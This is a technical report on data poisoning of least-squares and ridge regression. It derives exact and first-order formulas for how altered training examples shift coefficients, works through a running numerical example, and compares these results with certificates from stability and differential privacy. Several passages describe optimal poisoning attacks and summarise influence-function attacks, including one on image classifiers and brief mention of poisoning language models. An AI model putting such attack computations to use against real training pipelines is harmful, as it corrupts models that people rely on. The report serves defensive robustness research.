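# Least squares and ridge regression with poisoned training examples, compared with differentially private training

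## The estimators, the attacker and the error to bound

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a model's training data to change the resulting model. Linear regression is the simplest setting in which to study it, because the fitted model has a formula from which one can calculate the effect of an alteration. Two common defences for linear models are ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients to the ordinary fit, and differentially private training, which adds random noise somewhere in the procedure so that no single example has much effect on the result. The inventors of differentially private training meant it to protect the people in a dataset, but Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues note in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) that it also gives some resistance to poisoning, since changes to a few examples have only a limited effect on the model.

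Suppose a thousand examples give a best-fitting line of slope 0.5, and an attacker changes ten of them before the fit, moving each response by at most 2 and leaving the inputs unchanged. We want to bound how far the slope can move and how much worse the line can do on fresh, unpoisoned data. If a ridge penalty or private training would limit this damage, we also want to know how much accuracy it would lose without an attack. Trying a few attacks gives only a lower limit on the worst-case damage, because a better attack might exist. An upper limit requires a proof that covers every attack within the stated budget, and such a proved limit is called a certificate.

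### Least squares, ridge and a small dataset

The training data are n examples, each with an input xᵢ (a vector of d numbers) and a response yᵢ (one number). A linear model predicts θᵀx at the input x, where θ is a vector of d coefficients. Stack the inputs as the rows of an n × d matrix X and the responses in a vector y. Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the θ that minimises the sum of squared errors Σ(yᵢ − θᵀxᵢ)². When XᵀX is invertible, the answer is

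θ̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Ridge regression adds λ‖θ‖² to the same sum, for some chosen λ > 0, and its answer is

θ̂ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. Setting λ = 0 gives OLS back, and a larger λ pulls the coefficients towards zero.

Conventions for λ differ, which often leads to wrong constants. This report adds the penalty to the *sum* of squared errors. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) adds it to the *mean*, so its λ equals ours divided by n. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) also uses the mean but writes the penalty as (α/2)‖θ‖², so α = 2λ/n. With 1,000 examples, copying a constant without converting it gives an error of a factor of 1,000 for the first source and 500 for the second.

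The running example has one input, no intercept and n = 1,000. Half the inputs are 1 and half are −1. Every response is 1 or −1, and 750 responses agree in sign with their input while 250 do not. Spread the disagreements evenly over the two inputs, and the data consist of four kinds of example:

| Input x | Response y | Number of examples | OLS prediction | Residual | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
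| 1 | 1 | 375 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 1 | −1 | 125 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.001 |
| −1 | −1 | 375 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.001 |
| −1 | 1 | 125 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.001 |

With a single input, XᵀX is Σx² = 1,000 and Xᵀy is Σxy = 750 − 250 = 500, so the OLS slope is 0.5. An intercept would be zero because the four kinds of example balance. The ridge slope is 500/(1,000 + λ), which is 0.25 at λ = 1,000. The fit is deliberately poor, with a mean squared error of 0.75 at the best slope, compared with 1 for a model that always predicts 0.

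The last two columns of the table use the terms residual and leverage. The residual of an example is its response minus the fitted prediction, yᵢ − θ̂ᵀxᵢ. Its leverage is xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ, which measures how far the input lies from the region the rest of the data covers. Leverage depends only on the inputs. For a training example it lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of the whole training set sum to d, so the average is d/n. In the running example every leverage equals that average, 0.001. If one input changes from 1 to 10, that example's leverage becomes 100/1,099, or about 0.091, which is a hundred times the leverage of each other example.

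An example can influence the fit through a large residual or large leverage. *Insufficient Statistics Perturbation* (Brown, Hayase and colleagues, 2024) builds a private version of least squares around limits on both. It counts a dataset as good if no leverage exceeds L and no absolute residual exceeds R, and the data in the running example qualify with L = 0.001 and R = 1.5. It also cites the textbook rule of thumb that flags an example once its leverage passes 2d/n or 3d/n, which is 0.002 or 0.003 here. An attacker who changes responses mainly affects residuals, while one who changes inputs affects leverage and usually the residual too.

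### What the attacker may do

The attacker sees all n examples, knows the estimator and λ, and then changes at most k examples of their choice. They replace each chosen example (xᵢ, yᵢ) with (xᵢ + uᵢ, yᵢ + vᵢ), where ‖uᵢ‖ ≤ U and |vᵢ| ≤ V. The pair (uᵢ, vᵢ) is the shift, and k, U and V make up the budget. The attacker cannot change anything else in the pipeline.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) defines nearly the same bounded attacker for models trained by gradient descent. It measures an input shift by its largest coordinate, while ‖u‖ here is Euclidean length. In d dimensions, a shift within its limit U can have Euclidean length up to U√d, so the same numerical limit allows larger shifts there unless d = 1, when the two measures agree. It also has to fix the random starting point and the order in which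 training visits the examples, because gradient descent depends on both, whereas OLS and ridge have closed formulas that depend on neither.

Few real attackers know this much, but a bound that holds against a fully informed attacker also holds against a less informed one, though it may be looser than necessary. For private training, the attacker must not know everything. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, assume the attacker knows the data, the training procedure and the distribution of its random noise, but not the actual noise draw. If the attacker knew the draw in advance, the procedure would be deterministic from the attacker's point of view and the privacy guarantee would no longer apply.

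Without the limits U and V, a single poisoned example can move the OLS coefficients arbitrarily far. In the running data, changing one response at input 1 from 1 to 1,001 moves the slope from 0.5 to 1.5. In robust statistics, this property is called a breakdown point of 0, as Hammoudeh and Lowd recount in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022).

Other papers set the budget differently, and a bound for one budget need not transfer to another.

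*Arbitrary replacement* drops U and V and keeps only k. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2025) describes the standard version, strong contamination, in which the attacker inspects the sample and then replaces a fraction η of it with anything. Replacing 10 of 1,000 examples gives η = 0.01. An older model from the statistician Peter Huber has a weaker attacker, who can only add bad points and does not see the honest sample first.

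Replacement attacks are usually restricted to a bounded domain. Suppose the person fitting the line accepts only inputs and responses between −1 and 1. Any replacement then shifts the input and the response by at most 2 each, so a certificate for U = V = 2 covers it. A certificate against replacement within the domain may not cover all such shifts, because a shift of 2 could move an input from 1 to 3. Differential privacy guards against replacement, so its definition alone gives no better guarantee against an attacker who can change responses by only 0.01 than against one who can rewrite the whole example. Bounds that use U and V directly can give a stronger guarantee against the weaker attacker.

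*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) treats *removal* as a separate case, mainly because people sometimes have a legal right to have their data deleted. For OLS and ridge in the form above, removal is a special case of replacement if the model has no intercept and the penalty does not scale with n. An example with x = 0 and y = 0 contributes nothing to XᵀX or Xᵀy, so deleting an example has the same effect as overwriting it with zeros. *Addition* leaves all the honest examples in place, whereas replacing k of them leaves only n − k. Replacing an example is equivalent to removing it and adding another.

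### Changing inputs after training is a different problem

A search for "robust linear regression" or "adversarial linear regression" mostly turns up work on a different problem, in which the training data are clean but someone may alter an input at prediction time, as with adversarial examples in image recognition. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) explicitly distinguishes these attacks from attacks on the training data.

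The confusion is understandable, because the method that defends against altered inputs also perturbs training examples, on paper. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, write adversarial linear regression as minimising, over θ,

(1/n) Σ max ((xᵢ + Δxᵢ)ᵀθ − yᵢ)² = (1/n) Σ (|xᵢᵀθ − yᵢ| + ρ‖θ‖)²,

where each maximum runs over all Δxᵢ of length at most ρ. (They allow other measures of length, and then the norm on the right changes to match.) Every input moves, the responses stay where they are, and the worst Δxᵢ depends on the candidate θ. So the person fitting the model moves first and the imagined attacker replies. In poisoning the attacker moves first, k examples change for good, and the fit then takes the altered data at face value.

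On the unpoisoned running data with ρ = 0.1, this objective has its minimum at a slope of about 0.44. This is below the ordinary slope of 0.5 because a flatter line's predictions change less when an input is nudged. A ridge penalty of λ = 137.5 would give the same slope. An attacker who nudges one input by 0.1 at prediction time changes the ordinary line's prediction by 0.05, and only at that input. A poisoner changes the line itself, which changes the prediction at every input except 0.

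Robust linear regression has another meaning in the textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), which uses the term for guarding against the worst perturbation of each *column* of X, with a limit on the perturbation's total length. A 2008 theorem proves this equivalent to a penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients. The limit allows small errors across all 1,000 examples and does not involve k, and the perturbation is again chosen after the fit. Backdoor attacks use poisoned training data to make a model respond to a trigger planted in later inputs. Because they combine tampering before and after training, they are outside the attacker model used here.

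### Two quantities to bound, and the formula between them

Write θ̂ for the coefficients from clean data and θ̃ for those from poisoned data. The *prediction change* at a test input x is

g(x) = (θ̃ − θ̂)ᵀx.

This is what matters to an attacker with a particular target, who can succeed without causing errors for anyone else. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who poisons the training data so that the model approves their loan. It also reports that changing the labels of two training points out of thousands changed a digit classifier's prediction on one test image to "4".

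The other quantity is *test error*, the expected squared error on fresh, unpoisoned examples. It is the natural measure when the attacker wants to make the model worse in general, or when the owner has no particular input in mind.

The link between them takes one line of algebra. Let r = y − θ̂ᵀx be the clean model's error on a fresh example. The poisoned model's error there is r − g(x), so the squared error changes by g(x)² − 2r·g(x). Averaging over fresh examples gives

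rise in test error = E[g(x)²] − 2E[r·g(x)].

Suppose fresh examples follow the same proportions as the running data, and an attack lowers the OLS slope from 0.5 to 0.4. The prediction at x = 1 falls by 0.1, so the first term is 0.01. The second term is zero, because 0.5 is the best slope for these data and the errors of the best linear predictor are uncorrelated with the input. Test error rises only from 0.75 to 0.76, even though the slope changed by 20%.

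The squared error changes much more on individual examples. It rises by 0.11 at x = 1, y = 1 and falls by 0.29 at x = 1, y = −1. These changes mostly cancel in the average, but a bound that has to hold at every test point cannot use the cancellation. If |g(x)| ≤ G and |r| ≤ R everywhere, the best such bound on the rise is G² + 2RG. For G = 0.1 and R = 1.5 this is 0.31, which is 31 times the true rise in the average.

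The cancellation also depends on the clean slope being the best slope. Ridge at λ = 1,000 has a clean slope of 0.25, which is not the best, so the second term no longer vanishes. Its clean test error is 0.8125. Moving the slope down by the same 0.1, to 0.15, increases test error by 0.06, six times the increase for OLS. Moving it up by 0.1 reduces test error by 0.04. When an estimator's clean slope is away from the best fit, a small shift changes test error roughly in proportion to the shift, whereas for OLS the change is proportional to the square of the shift.

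Brown and colleagues use the same expansion to calculate how much error their private estimator's noise adds. In their case the second term averages to zero because the noise has mean zero and is independent of the data. An attacker's shift need not have either property, so the second term can remain.

Neither quantity is enough alone. A procedure that ignores the data and always outputs a slope of 0 has zero prediction change under any attack, but its test error is 1. Any certificate therefore needs to include the clean test error.

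### Uniform stability and differential privacy

Two general definitions limit how much a training procedure may depend on a single example. Two datasets are neighbours if they have the same size and differ in one example.

A procedure A has *uniform stability* γ if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every test point (x, y),

|ℓ(A(D); x, y) − ℓ(A(D′); x, y)| ≤ γ,

where ℓ is the loss, here squared error. For a randomised procedure, the expected loss over its randomness takes the place of ℓ. Zhao gives the definition in this form. Bousquet and Elisseeff, whose paper made the notion standard, define it by *removing* an example, and point out that a procedure with constant β in their sense has at most 2β under replacement. So a constant from their paper needs doubling before it says anything about a changed example. They wanted to know how far training error can stray from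 test error and had no attacker in mind. But the condition has to hold for every allowed dataset, so it holds for examples that somebody picked out of malice, as long as those examples are ones the definition allows.

OLS has no finite γ without limits on the data, as the example with the response of 1,001 illustrated. Ridge has a finite γ once inputs and responses are bounded, and this γ shrinks as λ grows.

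A randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-*differentially private* if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities are over the noise inside A, with the data fixed. Suppose ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, and A returns a slope below 0.3 with probability 0.01 on the clean data. After an attacker replaces one example with any other that A accepts, that probability is at most 2.718 × 0.01 + 0.00001, or about 0.027. The same formula bounds the probability of any other event. The guarantee for k replaced examples, called group privacy, is weaker.

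Uniform stability limits how much changing one training example can change the loss at any test point, while differential privacy limits how much it can change the whole distribution of outputs. Zhao observes that an algorithm can be uniformly stable without being differentially private. Two coefficient vectors can be far apart and still give almost the same predictions, for instance when they differ only in a direction in which the inputs rarely point. OLS and ridge are never differentially private with δ < 1, however large λ is, because they are deterministic and some pair of neighbouring datasets gives different answers. Private training therefore has to add noise.

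*Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) treats differential privacy as a form of stability for distributions. It notes that anything computed from a private output, without going back to the data, is private with the same ε and δ. This property makes differential privacy useful against poisoning, because a guarantee about the coefficients also covers the prediction at a chosen input and the loss on a fresh example, the two quantities the attacker might target.

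## Computing the effect of one shifted example

When an attacker changes a single example from (x, y) to (x′, y′) = (x + u, y + v), the resulting change in the OLS or ridge coefficients has an exact formula. The formula holds for shifts of any size and takes a few lines to derive.

### The exact formula

Let G = XᵀX + λI, computed from the clean data, with λ = 0 for OLS. (G stood above for a bound on the prediction change. From here on it is this matrix.) Let c = Xᵀy, the sum over the clean examples of response times input. The clean coefficients solve

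Gθ̂ = c.

Both G and c are sums over examples, so the attack swaps one term in each. The poisoned coefficients solve

G′θ̃ = c − yx + y′x′, where G′ = G − xxᵀ + x′x′ᵀ.

Now multiply the old coefficients by the new matrix:

G′θ̂ = c − (θ̂ᵀx)x + (θ̂ᵀx′)x′.

Subtract this line from the one for θ̃. The c cancels, and the other terms pair up into residuals. With r = y − θ̂ᵀx for the old example and r′ = y′ − θ̂ᵀx′ for the new one,

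θ̃ − θ̂ = G′⁻¹(r′x′ − rx).

Both residuals use the old coefficients, so the right-hand side can be computed without refitting. Suppose one example in the running data moves from (1, 1) to (−30, 1) under OLS. Then r = 0.5 and r′ = 1 + 15 = 16, so the bracket is 16 × (−30) − 0.5 = −480.5. The new matrix is the single number 1,000 − 1 + 900 = 1,899. The slope changes by −480.5 / 1,899 = −0.253, from 0.5 to 0.247, and refitting the line gives the same answer.

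*Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) uses the same subtraction to find the effect of deleting any set of examples, with or without a ridge penalty. Deleting one example is the same as shifting it to x′ = 0, y′ = 0.

The formula needs G′ to be invertible, which ridge regression guarantees. For OLS, G′ can be singular only if the other n − 1 examples do not determine a unique fit by themselves, for instance when the shifted example was the only one whose input had any component in some direction.

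The prediction change at a test input z is therefore

g(z) = r′ · zᵀG′⁻¹x′ − r · zᵀG′⁻¹x.

Each term is a residual times a number that measures how strongly a training input bears on z. *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (Zhang, Amin and Perakis, 2026) arrives at a similar product of residual and "input alignment" for linear models whose predictions are used in a linear program.

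### Shifting the response, the input or both

Take one of the 375 examples at (1, 1) in the running data and move it to (a, b). The other 999 examples contribute 999 to Σx² and 499 to Σxy, so the new OLS slope is

(499 + ab) / (999 + a²).

Four choices of (a, b) show how the effects of the two kinds of shift differ. The clean slope is 0.5 and the clean test error is 0.75.

| Example moves to | New slope | Its leverage afterwards | Test error |
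|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −99) | 0.400 | 0.001 | 0.76 |
| (−30, 1) | 0.247 | 0.474 | 0.81 |
| (−100, 1) | 0.036 | 0.909 | 0.97 |
| (−30, 100) | −1.32 | 0.474 | 4.05 |

A response shift leaves G alone and adds v to the residual, so the formula collapses to

θ̃ − θ̂ = vG⁻¹x.

The change is proportional to v, so it has no upper limit. It does not depend on the example's original response or on how well the line fitted that example. An attacker who can change only responses therefore moves the prediction at a target z the most by choosing the example with the largest |zᵀG⁻¹x|. At the example's own input, the OLS prediction moves by v times the leverage. In the running data, shifting the response by one unit moves the slope by 0.001, so moving the slope from 0.5 to 0.4 takes a shift of 100.

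An input shift changes G′ as well, and with one input variable there is a helpful way to see the result. The new slope is a weighted average,

(1 − h) · 0.4995 + h · (b/a), with h = a²/(999 + a²).

Here 0.4995 is the slope fitted to the other 999 examples alone, b/a is the slope of the line from the origin through the poisoned point, and the weight h is that point's leverage in the poisoned data. Moving the input far out raises h towards 1, but if the response stays at 1, b/a shrinks towards zero, so the damage levels off. Moving this input to −100 removes 93% of the slope, and the lowest slope that any position of the input can produce is −0.0005, at a = −999. Even there, the test error is 1.0005, practically the same as for a model that always predicts 0.

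With several input variables, the same thing happens along the direction of x′. If x′ is very large and its response stays modest, least squares has to make the prediction at x′ close to that response, so the coefficient vector has almost no component along x′. Its components in other directions may also change if the inputs are correlated.

Shifting the input and response together removes the ceiling. Moving only the response from 1 to 100 raises the slope to 0.599, and moving only the input from 1 to −30 lowers it to 0.247. Doing both gives −1.32, because the input shift gives the point a weight of 0.474 and the response shift then gives the line through the point a slope of −3.33. The two separate changes add up to −0.15, but the actual change is −1.82.

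When the response b is large, the attacker's example changes the slope mainly through the term ab/(999 + a²), which is largest in size at an input of a = ±√999, or about ±31.6. In general, the best input size is about √Σx², summed over the other examples. At an input of 31.6, each unit of response moves the slope by 1/(2 × 31.6), or about 0.016, which is 16 times the rate at an input of 1. Beyond that point, increasing the input reduces the effect, because b/a shrinks proportionally faster than the example's weight, a²/(999 + a²), grows.

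For any fixed input shift u, G′ does not depend on the response shift v and r′ is linear in v. The prediction change is therefore linear in v, and the worst v is always +V or −V. Finding the worst attack then only requires a search over u. The worst u may be smaller than the limit, so checking only the largest allowed input shifts can miss the worst attack.

The next table applies this to the running data. The attacker may choose any one of the 1,000 examples and shift its response, its input, or both, each by up to the stated limit. Each entry is the lowest slope the attacker can produce.

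| Limit on each shift | Response only | Input only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.494 | 0.488 |
| 10 | 0.490 | 0.438 | 0.339 |
| 30 | 0.470 | 0.240 | −0.235 |
| 100 | 0.400 | 0.036 | −1.37 |

With a limit of 2, the strongest attack moves an example from (1, −1) to (3, −3). This changes the slope by 0.012, about six times as much as any replacement that stays between −1 and 1 could, because the shift triples both the input and the response. Such a replacement can lower the slope only to 0.498. With a limit of 100, the strongest attack moves an example from (1, 1) to about (−37, 101). Moving the input all the way to −99 would be a weaker attack, giving a slope of −0.88.

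A high-leverage attack can also be hard to spot from the residuals. Hammoudeh and Lowd recount that several early outlier tests picked the example with the largest absolute residual. This is the right choice if outliers come from a shift in the mean of normally distributed data, but Cook and Weisberg later proved that it can be wrong under other assumptions. In the running data, moving (1, 1) to (−1000, 1) lowers the slope to −0.0005. The poisoned example then has the smallest residual in the dataset, about 0.5, while every other example has one of about 1 in absolute value. The poisoned example is still easy to identify from its leverage, which is 0.999.

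### The best single point under a norm budget

Separate limits on u and v require a small search, but a slightly different attacker has a closed-form answer. In *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2020), the attacker adds one example (x₀, y₀) to the data, with the length of the whole vector (x₀, y₀) limited to η, and tries to push one chosen coefficient as far as possible.

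With A = (XᵀX)⁻¹, the added point changes the coefficients by

Ax₀(y₀ − θ̂ᵀx₀) / (1 + x₀ᵀAx₀).

Adding a point uses the same exact formula, with an example that starts at zero. The change in coefficient i is a ratio of two quadratic functions of the added point. This ratio is not convex, so an ordinary descent method could get stuck in a poor local optimum. Li and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the point so that the denominator becomes part of the constraint. The problem is then to minimise one quadratic form under one quadratic constraint, and its dual has the same optimal value even though the problem is not convex. The optimality conditions reduce it to finding an eigenvalue of a matrix that has exactly one negative eigenvalue (for pushing the coefficient down) and one positive eigenvalue (for pushing it up).

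Let p be column i of A and K = (I + η²A)⁻¹. After some simplification, the lowest and highest values that one added point can give coefficient i are

θ̂ᵢ + (η²/2) · [−pᵀKθ̂ ± √(pᵀKp · (1 + θ̂ᵀKθ̂))].

Since no other point within the budget can do better, the formula gives both the best attack and a certificate for that budget.

In the running data, A is 0.001 and θ̂ is 0.5. A point of length 1 can lower the slope no further than 0.4992, one of length 10 than 0.424, and one of length 100 than −1.25. The point of length 100 that lowers it most is near (−33, 94). For small η, the change in slope is about 0.0008η². Once η is well past √Σx², the change grows by about 0.016 per unit of η. This is the same rate as before, and the best input is again close to 31.6 in size.

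The formula applies to a replacement if A and θ̂ are computed without the example that the attacker would overwrite. The budget then limits where the new example ends up, regardless of how far that is from the original. Li and colleagues note that a ridge penalty changes only the matrix A and leaves the rest of the analysis the same.

They tested the attack on 536 records from the Istanbul Stock Exchange, using a linear model that predicts the exchange's returns from seven international indexes. In one experiment they tried to make the fourth coefficient as small as possible with η = 0.2, and in another they tried to bring the fifth close to zero with η = 0.1. For comparison, they generated 10,000 random points of the same length and kept the best. In both experiments their computed point did much better than the best random one, and adding it to the data greatly changed the targeted coefficient.

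The effect of a budget depends on the scale of the data. In the running data, a budget of 0.2 could move the slope by only 0.00003. But daily stock returns are mostly around 0.01, so a point of length 0.2 is far outside that dataset.

The attack also noticeably moved the sixth and seventh coefficients, which might alert someone who knew their approximate values. Li and colleagues therefore posed a second problem, in which the attacker changes one coefficient while changing the others as little as possible. The objective is a ratio of fourth-degree polynomials. The problem has no closed-form solution, so they solve it with a sequence of semidefinite programs (convex problems over matrices). In their experiments, a short sequence always reached the global optimum. With η = 1, the method brought the sixth coefficient to zero and left the others unchanged. Projected gradient descent, a simpler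 method, did about as well up to a budget of 0.7 and then became worse as the budget grew, apparently because it tends to settle on the boundary of the allowed set.

Their most powerful attacker may add any rank-one matrix to X, which can alter every input at once. If the total size of the change (the square root of the sum of squared entries) reaches the smallest singular value of X, the attacker can make the coefficient arbitrarily large. In the running data this threshold is √1,000, or 31.6. The attacker does this by shrinking all the inputs towards zero. Shrinking every input from ±1 to ±0.1, a total change of 28.5, raises the slope from 0.5 to 5. By contrast, shifting the input of only one example, by any amount, keeps the slope between about −0.0005 and 0.502.

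### The first-order estimate

Most models have no exact formula for the effect of changing one training example. The usual substitute is an *influence function*, the derivative of the fitted coefficients with respect to the weight of one example. Hampel introduced influence functions in robust statistics in 1974. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them to modern machine learning and extended them from deleting examples to altering them. Linear regression is good for checking these estimates because the exact effect can be computed.

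Koh and Liang treat an altered example as a transfer of weight: take weight 1/n off the old version and put it on the new one. Differentiating with respect to the transferred weight, and then pretending that the derivative stays constant through the whole transfer, gives an estimate of the change. For OLS and ridge it is

G⁻¹(r′x′ − rx).

This estimate is the exact formula with the old matrix G in place of G′. Their paper prints the general version of this step with the wrong sign, so anyone copying it should check it on a small example. As they point out, the shift itself need not be small, and the estimate can handle a flipped label. It is exact for a response shift, because G does not change, but too big for a large input shift, because it ignores the extra weight in G′ that makes the effect level off.

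If the shift is small, one can differentiate with respect to the shift as well. Expanding the bracket gives

r′x′ − rx = ru + (v − θ̂ᵀu)x + (v − θ̂ᵀu)u,

and the last term is second order. Dropping it, and keeping the old G, gives the derivative estimate

G⁻¹[ru + (v − θ̂ᵀu)x].

With one input variable this is [(r − θ̂x)u + xv]/G. At the example (1, 1) the residual is 0.5 and the prediction θ̂x is also 0.5, so the coefficient of u is exactly zero. To first order, moving this input does nothing. The exact change from an input shift alone is −0.5u²/(1,000 + 2u + u²), which starts out proportional to u² and approaches −0.5 for very large shifts. Here are both estimates for the four attacks above:

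| Example moves to | Exact slope | Weight-transfer estimate | Derivative estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −99) | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| (−30, 1) | 0.247 | 0.020 | 0.500 |
| (−100, 1) | 0.036 | −4.60 | 0.500 |
| (−30, 100) | −1.32 | −2.95 | 0.599 |

In the last row, the derivative estimate has the wrong sign because the joint attack works through the product uv, which a first-order estimate drops.

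The derivative is zero for all 750 examples whose response agrees in sign with their input, so ranking the training data by sensitivity to small input changes would give three quarters of it a score of zero. For the other 250 the derivative is informative, but it soon becomes inaccurate as the shift grows. At (1, −1) it is −0.002 per unit of input. For a shift of 10 it predicts a slope of 0.480, but the true slope is 0.438. For a shift of 30 it predicts 0.440, but the true slope is 0.240. The estimate understates the damage for shifts below 248 and exaggerates it for larger ones.

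Neither estimate can serve as a certificate, because the derivative can leave out nearly all of the effect and the weight-transfer estimate can be wrong by a factor of 11, as it is for the move to (−100, 1).

The influence function always underestimates the effect of deleting an example. It estimates the change as −G⁻¹rx, and the exact change is that divided by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage (for ridge, xᵀG⁻¹x). The shortfall is therefore proportionally largest for high-leverage examples, which can change the fit most. Deleting the poisoned example (−30, 100) would raise the slope by 1.82, but the influence estimate is 0.96. If the poisoned example is (−100, 1) instead, the true effect is 0.46 and the estimate is 0.04.

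*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes dividing by 1 − h as a routine correction. This gives a single Newton step, which jumps to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the new objective. The step is exact for one deleted example in linear regression because the objective is already quadratic. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction on logistic regression with five datasets of images, text and audio, deleting between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples and refitting each time. The ordinary influence function typically underestimated the effect of the deletions, while the corrected one was close to the true effect in nearly every case. The two estimates differed little when there were many more examples than features, or when the penalty on the coefficients was strong.

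Rubinstein and Hopkins also ran a small poisoning test. They added one mislabelled image, such as a car labelled "truck", to a classifier's training data and estimated how much deleting it would change the prediction for that image. The uncorrected estimate was again too low. They do not expect their correction to be a secure general defence against poisoning, and an attacker who knew about it could plan around it.

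*Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) derives the same factor while studying how easily an outsider can tell that a given example was in the training data. It also shows that as h approaches 1, the influence estimate captures only a share of order (1 − h)² of the true change in the example's loss, and the Newton step a share of order 1 − h. Even the Newton step's share goes to zero, because both methods estimate the change in loss from its gradient alone.

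### Influence functions as an attack

Koh and Liang also used their derivative to build poisoned images. They retrained only the top layer of an image classifier, the Inception v3 network, to tell dogs from fish, using 900 training images of each. With the lower layers frozen, this amounts to logistic regression on the features that the network computes, so the setting is closer to linear regression than the use of a neural network suggests. The model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly.

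They tried to flip each of those 591 predictions by altering training images. The attack used the derivative estimate to nudge every pixel in the direction that would most increase the loss on the target, then retrained the top layer, and repeated both steps up to 100 times. The altered image had to round to the same 8-bit pixel values as the original, so that a person could see no difference. Altering one training image out of 1,800 flipped 335 of the 591 predictions (57%). Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. In a separate test, altering one training image flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 photographs of the first author's dog.

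The linear formulas account for much of this. The pixel changes were under 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but in the network's feature space they were about as large as that distance, so the linear layer received a large shift. Koh and Liang observed that the attack pushed the example in a direction in which the training data vary little, which for a linear model is where G′⁻¹ is large. There were many such directions because the dataset had 1,800 examples and 2,048 features. They also found that ambiguous or mislabelled images made the best targets. Such images have large losses, which have the same effect as large residuals in least squares.

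The 2017 experiment showed that invisible changes to training images could flip particular predictions of an accurate network. The setting favoured the attacker, who knew the model, could retrain it at every step and faced a small training set. Koh and Liang expected attacks to become harder with more data. The attacker must also be able to supply the training pipeline with inputs at higher than 8-bit precision, because storing an altered image in an ordinary 8-bit format would erase the alteration.

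Later work found influence estimates less reliable when the whole network is trained. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) compared several architectures and found the estimates fairly accurate in small, shallow networks but often wrong in deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) offers an explanation. In a neural network, the usual estimate is a poor match for the effect of deleting an example and retraining, but a good match for a different quantity, which the paper calls the proximal Bregman response function.

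For language models, the evidence is mixed. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that have a given property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact. They checked whether those sentences got high influence scores. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property, and the results varied with the method, model size and kind of property.

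The closest successor to Koh and Liang's attack is Infusion, a 2026 method by Rosser and colleagues that uses influence functions to choose and alter existing training examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that Infusion changes behaviour reliably only in vision models, and that in transformers and language models its effect fades as training goes on.

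## Bounding the effect of several shifted examples

When the attacker shifts k examples instead of one, the exact formula keeps its shape and gains a sum. Let S be the set of shifted examples, and let each example i in S move from (xᵢ, yᵢ) to (xᵢ′, yᵢ′). The subtraction that gave the one-example formula works for any number of swapped terms, so

θ̃ − θ̂ = G′⁻¹ Σ (rᵢ′xᵢ′ − rᵢxᵢ), where G′ = G + Σ (xᵢ′xᵢ′ᵀ − xᵢxᵢᵀ).

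Both sums run over S, and every residual uses the clean coefficients. Evaluating one attack takes one linear solve. A certificate has to cover every choice of S and every allowed shift. This is much harder because all k examples contribute to the same matrix G′, so their combined effect is not the sum of their separate effects.

### One poisoned example can hide another

Moving one of the running examples from (1, 1) to (−100, 1) lowers the OLS slope from 0.5 to 0.036. Adding the effects of two such moves would predict a slope of −0.43, but the actual slope is 0.014. The second move lowers the slope by only 0.022 because the first has already made Σx² eleven times larger.

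A defender who starts from the poisoned data and tests examples by deleting them one at a time can greatly underestimate their joint effect. Deleting either bad point raises the slope by only 0.022, while deleting both raises it by 0.485, eleven times the sum of the separate effects. Statisticians call this masking. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) proves a limiting case for a line without an intercept, with one point at (λ, λ) and another at (λ, λ + c). As λ grows, the sum of the two single-deletion effects goes to zero, but the effect of deleting both points goes to 1 minus the slope of the remaining data. In the running example, that limit would be 0.5.

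### Response shifts have an exact answer

If the attacker can move only responses, G′ equals G, as it did for a single example, and the prediction change at a test input z is

g(z) = Σ vᵢwᵢ, with wᵢ = zᵀG⁻¹xᵢ.

The effects of shifting several responses add. With each |vᵢ| at most V, the largest possible change in the prediction is V times the sum of the k largest |wᵢ|. The attacker achieves it by shifting each of those k responses by V in the direction of its weight's sign. Computing this change takes one linear solve, n inner products and a sort. The same result holds for ridge regression, with λI included in G.

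In the running data, every weight at z = 1 has magnitude 0.001. An attacker who moves ten responses by at most 2 each can therefore move the slope by up to 0.02, which raises test error from 0.75 to at most 0.7504.

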